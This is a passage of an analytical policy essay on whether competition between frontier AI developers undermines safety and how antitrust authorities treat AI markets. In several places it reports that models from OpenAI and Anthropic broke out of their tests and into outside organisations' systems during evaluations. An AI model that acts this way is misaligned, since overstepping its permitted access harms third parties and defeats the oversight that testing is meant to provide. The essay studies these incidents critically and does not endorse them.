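AI agents now do a growing share of research inside the companies, so their behaviour under competition matters too. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game. People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models. All of them faced the same incentives, so the structure of a race does not by itself determine how carefully the players act.

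The effect of falling behind also varied. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the human study's title. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference (84% when leading and 87% when last).

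The models may have understood the game poorly. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Most of the seven models compared were also small, cheap versions. The results are a reason to test the agents that companies use, but they are weak evidence about how executives behave.

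### What experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 risks, run from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered the same questions over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous ones. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, they rated "competitive dynamics" 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They put the probability that it would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6%, with a confidence interval from 12% to 22%.

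If companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the experts thought this probability would fall to about 7%. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks that start high have further to fall. But the probability for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, compared with less than half for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, so the panel seems to think racing is easier to fix than those risks. The study left each expert to imagine the precautions, so it is unclear which ones would work.

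The way the researchers chose the panel probably pushed the numbers up, because people who worry about AI risk are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. The researchers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and let anyone apply through a public form. Applicants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited by email or nomination, 20% completed the survey. Each expert also rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

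The survey question also assumed the causal link. The definition shown to the experts described an AI race as "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so the experts judged how bad that would be, not whether it happens. When everyone on the panel picked their three top concerns from all 24 risks, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The Delphi study also isn't fully independent of the experiments, because Han, who co-wrote both of them, is one of its many authors. Many of the study's authors also served on the panel.

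People inside the companies see the competitive pressure first-hand. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed July's pacing statement, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", Axios reported. His view carries weight because he works there, but he is predicting where the race leads, not identifying a precaution that OpenAI skipped.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

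Public evidence of shortened testing is limited. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, since OpenAI's updated procedures also relied on automated tests. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Neither news report establishes that competition with a rival caused the reported changes.

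The companies' written policies are better evidence, because they mention rivals explicitly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause and to a change that made testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

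These conditions are less strict than they look. The third is easiest to meet after a rival has released a dangerous model, because a second one then adds less to the overall risk. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but on 1 September it was still linking to the April 2025 version.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause, whatever other companies did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Later versions kept that approach until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*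 (2026) explains that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This text took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now contains two promises to delay highly capable models. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay them until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such models can make a strong case of this kind, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay if it has to. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation people fear from a race. In that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company was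 no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first.

The gap can be large, as in the policy's row on models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt protection that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, which it thinks would mean roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. It promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as its existing ones, whose security standard does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders. This is about the closest any company has come to stating publicly how much safety it gives up because it cannot bind its rivals.

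But the only evidence of Anthropic's motives is its own account. A company that found the old standard too expensive, or technically out of reach, would also have reason to blame the competition. Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it describes, with one company pausing while others race on, "has not yet arisen". Both companies' clauses therefore show that they expect competition to weaken safeguards and have prepared for it, but not that competition has already weakened them.

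### Did haste cause the incidents of 2026?

The models in OpenAI's July breach got into at least one outside company besides Hugging Face. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. One would expect similar failures at two competing companies if the race had made both of them careless, but also if models had become better at escaping from tests than anybody had planned for.

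OpenAI's public explanation doesn't establish whether competitive pressure contributed to the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it was strengthening its monitoring, introducing security and alignment safeguards earlier in development, and applying stricter ones when it scales up the later stages of training. This implies that the earlier safeguards came too late for models this capable, but OpenAI did not say that this was because it was in a hurry. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency", in part to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI. That is a sign of competitive pressure, but he did not connect it to the breach.

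The two companies' incidents are strong evidence that frontier AI development can harm outsiders. But no published investigation has traced either company's incidents to haste, so for now they are weak evidence that competition was the cause.

### Models held back at a cost

OpenAI's response to the breach is also evidence against the simplest account of the race, in which no developer can slow down. The company paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Many research jobs remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute, a substantial amount when chips are scarce.

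OpenAI also gave its next model a rating that required stronger safeguards under the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra in September as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did the rating itself, and a company that cared only about speed would have been tempted to rate the model lower.

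Anthropic's best-known case of caution came before any public accident. On 7 April 2026, it revealed that Claude Mythos Preview had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and it kept the model from general release. Anthropic gave up an unknown amount of sales of what was then an exceptional product, but the restriction also benefited the company. A wave of attacks using the model would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and invited government action. Choi and colleagues' model predicts this kind of caution when a bad release would harm the company itself.

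Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and the company has since adopted a waiting period and a training delay. Amodei has an obvious interest in making that claim, but Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic, grants in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company sometimes does things he greatly appreciates "at substantial cost".

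Holding back a finished model doesn't by itself slow the capability race, because the company can still use it to build the next one. The decision to hold back Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that competition does not force companies to release everything they have, but much weaker evidence about how fast they develop new models. OpenAI's training pauses are more relevant to speed, but they followed a serious accident.

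Safety practices can also spread from one company to another. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose Anthropic. He reports that after a few of these conversations the other companies become much more interested in those practices, "almost without fail". This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but he names no company that changed its practices as a result.

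The best-documented example of a race to the top is the safety framework. METR first proposed responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic published one in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its governance framework of May 2026 that its approach draws on METR's proposal. According to GovAI, such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The laws now influence the frameworks too, as OpenAI's May framework uses legal definitions from the Californian and European laws. Some of the spread is therefore due to legislation rather than a race to the top.

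Weaker practices may also spread. In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic did something similar ten months later. However, Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

### What data would settle the question?

No study identifies the causal effect of competitive pressure on safety at a frontier company. Comparing safety over time can't isolate that effect, because models have become more capable, safety teams have grown and governments have passed new laws as competition has intensified. Comparing companies is also unreliable, since there are only a few and they differ in many other ways.

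Researchers could make progress on this question with fairly ordinary internal company records. For each model, they would need the planned and actual launch dates, the number of days testers had, the tests staff planned and then dropped, the share of compute used for safety, and the problems managers knew about at launch. They could then look at what happened when a rival unexpectedly launched a strong model. If companies cut short tests already under way, mainly for products that competed with the new model, competition would be the likely cause.

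Government action can create similar natural experiments. The Commerce Department's June order, which led Anthropic to suspend two models, should have eased the pressure on OpenAI. If competition shortens testing, OpenAI should have tested more thoroughly during the suspension. But the government also delayed GPT-5.6, so any extra testing could have resulted from either the delay or the reduced competition. An order or a long outage that affected only one company would be more informative.

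Incident counts alone would be misleading, because companies decide what to disclose, and a careful company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless one. Researchers would also need to know how many agent runs each company monitored and how many near misses it found.

Some of this information may soon exist. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities, and it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could examine the logs if the company let them. After a breach like the one in July, the evaluators could find out whether anyone had noticed the weakness beforehand, and whether nobody fixed it because of a launch date.

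## What would a policy aimed at prices protect?

AI companies publish their prices but keep their testing schedules private. Competition authorities also have long experience with prices and terms of sale. By December 2026, they had opened AI cases in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Those cases mostly concern businesses around frontier models, such as chips, messaging apps, office software and cloud services. None of the cases described below challenges what a frontier company charges for its best model.

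### What competition authorities look for

A company has market power if it can charge more, or offer worse quality, than it could if buyers had good alternatives. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe two ways to detect it. An authority can look for direct evidence, such as a price rise after a merger, or ask whether the market's structure favours monopoly. Quality is hard to measure, so courts sometimes look at how easily customers can switch and new products can enter.

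US antitrust law does not forbid a company from charging high prices if it won its position fairly. Authorities therefore focus on conduct that keeps rivals out or locks buyers in. For example, a company might deny rivals access to something they need (exclusion), make customers take one product to get another (tying), or buy a firm that its competitors depend on.

Prices can also be too low. A company may sell below cost until its rivals leave, then raise prices. US courts require proof that the price was below cost and that the company could probably recover its losses later. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter does not prove that it sold below cost. Training a model is expensive but answering one more prompt is cheap, so a company can make money on every answer and still lose money overall. Recovering the losses would also be hard if Goldstein and Salib are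 right that cheaper imitators are never far behind.

### The cases so far

The case that has gone furthest concerns the exclusion of rivals. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, from the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. From January 2026 only Meta's own assistant remained. In March Meta readmitted rivals for a fee, but the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest.

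Meta said it would appeal the order, calling it "regulatory overreach" that lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). OpenAI has little need for the help, but the order also covers small assistants such as Luzia and Poke. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The Commission is protecting users' choice of assistant and the entry of new companies, which doesn't require showing that consumers overpaid.

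In the United States, the main target is Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, which is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Justice Department is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). If Hugging Face favoured Nvidia's software, developers would find it harder to move to other chips, and Nvidia could charge more for its own. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other suppliers.

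The department's wider investigation of Nvidia has run for years. According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting, officials are also looking into possible tying, where Nvidia may have offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors. In the same article, a spokesperson says the department will keep prioritising the development of superintelligence. An authority with that priority is unlikely to count a faster race as a harm.

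The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other US antitrust agency, is reportedly investigating the chip designer Arm. The FTC (2025) earlier published a staff report on partnerships between AI developers and the largest cloud companies, which supply the developers with computing and sometimes compete with them.

European authorities are also examining the Hugging Face deal, but their power to review it is less certain. EU merger review normally requires at least two of the firms to have EU turnover above €250 million each, while Hugging Face's total annual revenue is $150 million (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). The European Court of Justice is due to rule in December on an earlier Nvidia purchase that also fell below the threshold.

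The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a very large company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then set rules for its conduct there. In 2025 it gave Google this status in search. The status covers Google's AI-generated search answers but, for now, not its Gemini assistant. In October 2026 the CMA proposed the same status for Microsoft's business software. *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (CMA, 2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a decision. The CMA is considering whether bundling, default settings and poor compatibility with rival products limit customers' choices.

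Another British inquiry comes closest to an ordinary complaint about price. Microsoft raised the price of its 365 office subscription when it added its AI assistant, Copilot. The CMA is investigating whether Microsoft misled customers by obscuring a cheaper plan without Copilot (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

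The table below shows the list price of Anthropic's most capable models during 2026. The last column gives the cost of a job with five million input tokens and one million output tokens.

| Model | Month | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | more than $20 / $100 | more than $200 |
| Fable 5 | June | $10 / $50 | $100 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | $10 / $50 | $100 |
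| Fable 5.2 | November | $8 / $40 | $80 |

The price per token fell by more than 60% in seven months. If the newest model does a given job at least as well as Mythos Preview and uses no more tokens, the price of April's level of capability for that job has fallen by at least as much. Token use matters because November's 20% price cut saves nothing if Fable 5.2 uses 25% more tokens than its predecessor.

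Imitation pushes prices down further. Goldstein and Salib point out that open-weight developers consistently offer models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. Such models are much cheaper to train than the original frontier model, and many are free. (A free model still needs chips to run on, so using it at scale costs money.)

Customers still spend $20 to $200 a month on Anthropic's individual plans. The company negotiates large contracts privately, so outsiders can't see what discounts its biggest customers get.

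Spending can rise while the price of a fixed level of capability falls, because customers start using more capable models. Suppose a law firm pays $100 a month for document summaries. A year later the same summaries cost $20, but the firm also pays $300 for a newer model to draft contracts. Its bill has more than tripled, although the original work is 80% cheaper. The price of the newest model can also rise from one generation to the next if it does work that nothing else can do.

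Neither series shows whether buyers are paying too much. If the cost of serving a job falls from $50 to $10 and the price falls from $100 to $40, customers pay 60% less, but the seller's margin grows from half the price to three quarters. An authority has to ask how far the price would have fallen with stronger competition. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, whom Bologa quotes, argue that market power in AI does a "double harm" by raising AI prices and lowering the wages of displaced workers.

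### People who never bought anything

The main argument for treating the race differently is that buyers can do much more to protect themselves. A company can see the price before it pays, and if $80 is too much for a job, it can use a rival's model or do without. If the sellers fixed the price illegally, US law lets a direct buyer sue for three times its loss. The loss is also limited, since a buyer that knows what it is getting won't pay more than the product is worth to it.

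Hugging Face had none of these protections in July. It didn't know about OpenAI's test, so it could not decline it. It could at least detect the intrusion and learn who was responsible, whereas someone who falls ill in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start may never find out which model it was. Even a successful lawsuit could recover only what the company owns, so in a large enough disaster most victims would get nothing. The threat of damages would also do little to slow the company down beforehand, for the same reason.

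The European Commission plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' unauthorised entry into other organisations' systems, according to *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. The investigations could start as early as December. The organisations affected need not have been customers of either company, so lower prices would not have helped them.

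But the contrast is less sharp than it looks. If the allegation against Microsoft is right, some subscribers could not easily see that a cheaper plan existed. A business that has built its software around one model may find switching very expensive. Overcharging also hurts people who are outside the sale, as Hugging Face was, and who never appear in a lawsuit. A small clinic that would pay $90 for a job goes without it if market power holds the price at $100 when competition would have brought it down to $80.

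### Observed conduct and forecast disasters

A good argument for acting on prices instead is that authorities can already point to a ban on rival assistants, a bundle that came with a price rise, and high switching costs, while the largest harms from the race are forecasts. Governments have often been wrong about the dangers of new technology.

The evidence on the two sides differs, but only in degree. The breaches of 2026 happened, but the damage was modest. Most of the competition findings are still provisional. The Commission based its order to Meta on an infringement "at first sight", and the CMA's decision on Microsoft is only a proposal.

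Competition authorities also act on forecasts. When they review a merger, they predict what a company will do after it buys another. In the Meta case, the Commission stepped in before reaching a final view. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, explained in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the market could otherwise have "tipped" towards one company by the end of the investigation, and argued that some damage is almost impossible to repair. Her argument applies with more force to a catastrophe. However, the order to Meta only brought back terms that Meta had offered a few months earlier, and the Commission can lift it. A limit on development would do far more harm if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

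Whether overpricing or a catastrophe has the larger expected loss depends on the size of the catastrophe, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Anthropic's prices were 20% above the competitive level. With revenue of $17.0 billion a quarter, its customers would be overpaying by about $11 billion a year. The experts in the Delphi study gave a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, which could mean more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths. If the losses were $100 billion, the expected loss would be about $17 billion over roughly five years, or a little over $3 billion a year, less than the overcharge at one company.

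The answer changes if it means a million deaths. Valuing each life at $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies typically do, puts the loss at $10 trillion. Even if the chance were 1% instead of 16.6%, the expected loss would be $20 billion a year. Much of an overcharge also moves money from customers to shareholders, whereas deaths benefit nobody. The case for putting the race first therefore rests mainly on the worst outcomes, where the evidence is thinnest, and it requires a policy that would make those outcomes less likely.

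### How prices and the race affect each other

A government could not slow the race without affecting prices. Both price cuts in the table came with a new model, so if companies released new models less often, customers would probably wait longer for such cuts. Research that makes models more capable also tends to make them more efficient, so limiting capability could also slow gains in efficiency.

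If the leaders slowed down and the imitators didn't, the imitators' lag of about six months would shrink, and competition would drive the price of today's best capability towards the cost of running it. This effect would be weaker if the same limit applied to everyone near the frontier. In either case, customers would wait longer for abilities that no model has yet.

Price cuts can also speed up the race. Goldstein and Salib describe a theory in which a leader offers its models cheaply, gains a huge number of users, and trains on their data until nobody can catch up. They think this theory is out of date, because progress now depends more on the virtual environments where models practise hard problems than on user data. But a price cut that increases total revenue still pays for more chips. A competition authority would normally welcome a price cut, and it has no reason to ask whether the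 extra revenue will speed up development of the next model.

Goldstein and Salib oppose regulating prices directly. They argue that some market power rewards companies for innovating, so price controls could leave customers with higher prices and worse products in the long run. People who favour pacing might accept part of that trade-off, since a weaker reward for building the next model is roughly what they want. Ribera has said that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. If she is right, opening WhatsApp to more assistants would serve both aims. In the racing models, however, competition mostly increases risk.

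Slower research could benefit customers more directly by freeing chips to serve them. In Gan's model, safety takes 5% of compute and customers get whatever research doesn't use:

| Share for research | Share for customers | Length of takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 45% | 18 months |
| 25% | 70% | 22 months |
| 7.7% | 87% | 30 months |
| 0.06% | 95% | 69 months |

Compute doubles every six months in this model, so an increase in customers' share can be expressed as months of growth. Moving from the first row to the second gives customers 56% more capacity, equal to about four months of growth, and delays the most capable models by about four months. Moving to the third row nearly doubles customers' original capacity, equal to about six months of growth, but the delay rises to twelve months. The last row adds very little capacity and more than three further years of delay. A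 mild slowdown therefore gives customers most of the benefit.

The model has no prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall. Gan says that the shift of compute towards customers does not establish that they would benefit. Companies might keep prices high and leave some of the freed chips idle, or order fewer chips once progress slowed, whereas the model assumes that compute keeps growing. The answer also depends on how much customers value more capacity today compared with a better model next year. Anthropic's expensive short-notice rentals suggest that capacity is valuable now, but the published total doesn't separate customer use from research use.

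## Does having more competitors make the race more dangerous?

Competition authorities usually welcome another seller, because customers can turn to it when the others overcharge. But in most models of the capability race, adding a frontier company makes the others hurry. A merger that is bad for customers could therefore be good for safety, and a break-up that lowers prices could make a catastrophe more likely. The severity of this conflict depends largely on whether the rivals that keep prices down must also be the ones advancing the frontier.

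### Dividing the same chips among more companies

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Being first is enormously valuable, but AGI may also cause a catastrophe, which they call "doom". Each company splits its resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival.

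The central result is that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies (fragmentation), each company puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies have 60 units of compute each and spend half on speed. The industry spends 60 units on speed, and each company has 30 for safety. If four companies have 30 units each and spend 60% on speed, the industry spends 72 units on speed and each company has only 12 for safety. Most of the drop in each company's safety compute comes from the split itself, which matters less if companies share their safety findings.

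In the model, companies also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. A simple example shows why this can be rational. Suppose a company's payoff is −100 if doom occurs, whoever caused it, 50 if it wins and AGI is safe, and 0 if a rival wins and AGI is safe. If the chance of doom is 60% whoever wins, winning is worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40, and losing is worth −60. Every company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a company that expects a rival to build it still does better by winning. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

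Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of companies. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer, because companies can spend on safety as well as speed. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded race but increase it when there are few companies. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. To apply this advice, regulators would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number, which depends on how much the companies think AGI is worth and how likely they think doom is.

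The model supports consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and cautious public entry, each only in some conditions. A commitment works if one company can convincingly promise to go slowly and its rivals respond by slowing down too. Gan finds that this response depends on how many rivals there are. In a nearly even race between two companies, a small cut in research by one always slows the other. With three companies, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times the value of a company's ordinary business, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, they speed up when they can. A company that is unlikely to win does more research when its chances improve, while one that is already likely to win can slow down.

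The danger depends on more than the number of competitors. Cautious public entry, in which a government project puts safety ahead of speed, would add a competitor but could still lower the risk by encouraging private companies to be more careful. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-funded entrant would get far, since it would have to compete for scarce chips and for engineers whom Meta has reportedly offered $100 million. They make an exception for a project with a specific goal that the market is unlikely to pursue, and safety could be such a goal.

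### From two companies to four

Gan instead assumes that each company keeps its own compute when another joins, so a new entrant adds to the industry's resources rather than dividing them. This is more realistic when the entrant brings money for new data centres, while a fixed pool is more realistic when chips are scarce.

Racing is still worse with more companies. The table shows the hurdle, the reduction in hazard that would persuade a racing company to accept one more month of delay.

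| Companies | Discounting and hazard externality | Contest for the prize | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Each additional company gives the others another rival to take the prize from, and it lowers the share of the hazard that each company takes into account. By the same formula, a single company would have no contest to win and would take all of the hazard into account, so it would go as slowly as under a common rule, with a 6% risk. Most of the added risk is already present with three companies. A fifth company adds no risk in this version, because four companies already spend everything on research except the 5% set aside for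 safety.

These figures assume that, at a given research share, the industry's total hazard does not depend on the number of companies, so each of four companies contributes a quarter of it. That assumption is reasonable if the danger comes from the general level of the technology, but less so if each company's training runs and internal models add a separate chance of disaster, as the breaches at both OpenAI and Anthropic suggest.

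Gan therefore also fixes the hazard per company at its level in the three-company baseline. His formula then gives a hurdle of 7.5% with two companies, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three, each company's expected share of the prize shrinks relative to its ordinary business, so it has less reason to hurry. Five companies would each do research at the same rate as two, but the total hazard would be two and a half times as high. In every case Gan calculated, from one company to five, total risk rises with the number of companies, even where research shares fall. This is a numerical result for his baseline and may not hold in general.

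A similar effect appears in the timing of releases. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) describes a "concentration paradox", in which more developers lead to more premature releases. Suppose a model would reach 63% of its maximum quality after one year of development, companies discount profits at 10% a year, and the first to release gets 60% of the market. Qi's formulas then imply that a single company would wait 2.4 years and release a model at 91% of maximum quality, while two rivals would release after about 0.7 years, at 51%. But the paper is a preliminary draft, and it assumes that better models do less harm. That assumption fits an unreliable product much better than a model that is dangerous because it is good at hacking.

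Experiments offer little evidence either way. Pham and colleagues ran their game with three to five language models as well as with two. The incentive to play Unsafe grows with the number of players: against rivals who always play Safe, a single Unsafe turn gains 50 points of the prize with two players, 67 with three and 80 with five. But the models did not play Unsafe steadily more often as the group grew. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since the models may have understood the game poorly.

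### Would the market shrink to one company anyway?

Authorities may have little choice about the number of companies if AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may be one. Because training is a fixed cost, the average cost of an answer keeps falling as a company gains customers. Narechania and Sitaraman want government to consider regulating rates, funding competitors or building a public alternative before one company becomes too strong to regulate.

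Goldstein and Salib reply in the *Minnesota Law Review* that a large fixed cost leads to monopoly only if it is large compared with the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train and compare this with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. Several companies could pay that much and still make money. OpenAI and Anthropic also entered the market and overtook Google, even though Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in 2017 had far more money and computing power than any start-up. Both the market and the cost of competing in it have grown since then, as Anthropic's revenue and compute commitments show.

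Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that following the leading company is cheap. By one estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. Performance also improves slowly as compute increases, so a company can save a great deal by settling for a slightly weaker model. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that now that the research exists, anyone can build a model as good as V3 for about the same amount.

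The argument is stronger for older models than for recent ones. If costs halve every eight months, a follower that waits six months saves only about 40%, so matching a $1 billion model would still cost about $600 million.

Even so, the argument eases the conflict between competition and safety. Followers can hold down the price of last year's capability without building anything more capable than the leaders have. A market could then have a few companies at the frontier and many sellers just behind it. Goldstein and Salib think this arrangement may be nearly ideal for innovation, which their theory predicts is fastest when companies face some competition but can still profit from being ahead. They count roughly four companies at the frontier, and in Gan's model four companies race almost as fast as they can. Both assessments can be right, because fast innovation is what makes the race dangerous.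 Goldstein and Salib say they are very sympathetic to concerns about existential risk but treat them as a separate question from market power, and the two can't be separated if Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are right.

### What cheap following does to the prize

If rivals can match a new model within months, its developer has only a short time to charge more than they do, so the prize for being first is smaller. When Gan cuts the prize from three times the value of a company's ordinary business to exactly that value, the risk falls from 75% to 49%, the same effect as halving κ, the strength of the contest, so on this account imitators make the race safer.

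But imitation also makes delay more expensive. Suppose a company earns an extra $1 billion for every month in which nobody can match its best model. If rivals need two years to catch up, the company loses nothing by launching its next model a month late, as long as it still launches before they catch up. If they need six months and it launches a new model every six months, a month's delay costs it $1 billion. Cheap imitation therefore reduces what each model earns but forces the leader to replace it sooner. Goldstein and Salib welcome this pressure as a spur to innovation. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the prize comes from selling each model and how much from one lasting lead.

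A lasting lead matters more if AI takes over AI research. In Gan's scenario, racing companies need about 15 months to get halfway from automated engineering to superhuman science, and only about three more to finish. A follower six months behind would not yet be halfway when the leader finished. How quickly followers catch up today is therefore weak evidence about the prize the companies are racing for, especially if the leader keeps its best models internal, leaving followers nothing to copy.

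Followers also add dangers. When a free model reaches a dangerous level of skill six months after the leading models did, many more people can use it, and its developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. An authority that relies on followers to keep prices down also accepts this risk.

### The case against a single careful company

There are several reasons not to aim for a single frontier company, even though the table, taken literally, suggests that one is the safest number. Gan's single company goes slowly to protect its own stake, which doesn't include most of what everyone else would lose. Qi's analysis distinguishes between the harm caused by rushing to beat a rival and the harm caused by ignoring the public's safety, and the second remains even with only one company.

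A single company would also have more power over everyone else. Customers, employees and governments could not credibly threaten to go elsewhere, and a company with the only advanced AI could turn economic dominance into political control. Rivals also help reveal problems. Anthropic found evidence of breaches by its own models after OpenAI disclosed one. A monopolist would have more reason to keep quiet about problems, and outsiders would have no other company to compare it with.

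Having more competitors also reduces the danger of a single point of failure. When Anthropic suspended its two newest models under a government order in June, its customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. For more advanced AI, *the polarity problem draft* offers a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. With ten independent AGIs, the chance that at least one shares those values rises to 65%, but the chance that all of them do is one in ten billion. More systems are safer if a good one can restrain the others, but more dangerous if a single bad one can cause a catastrophe. The ten would probably not be independent, since companies use similar methods.

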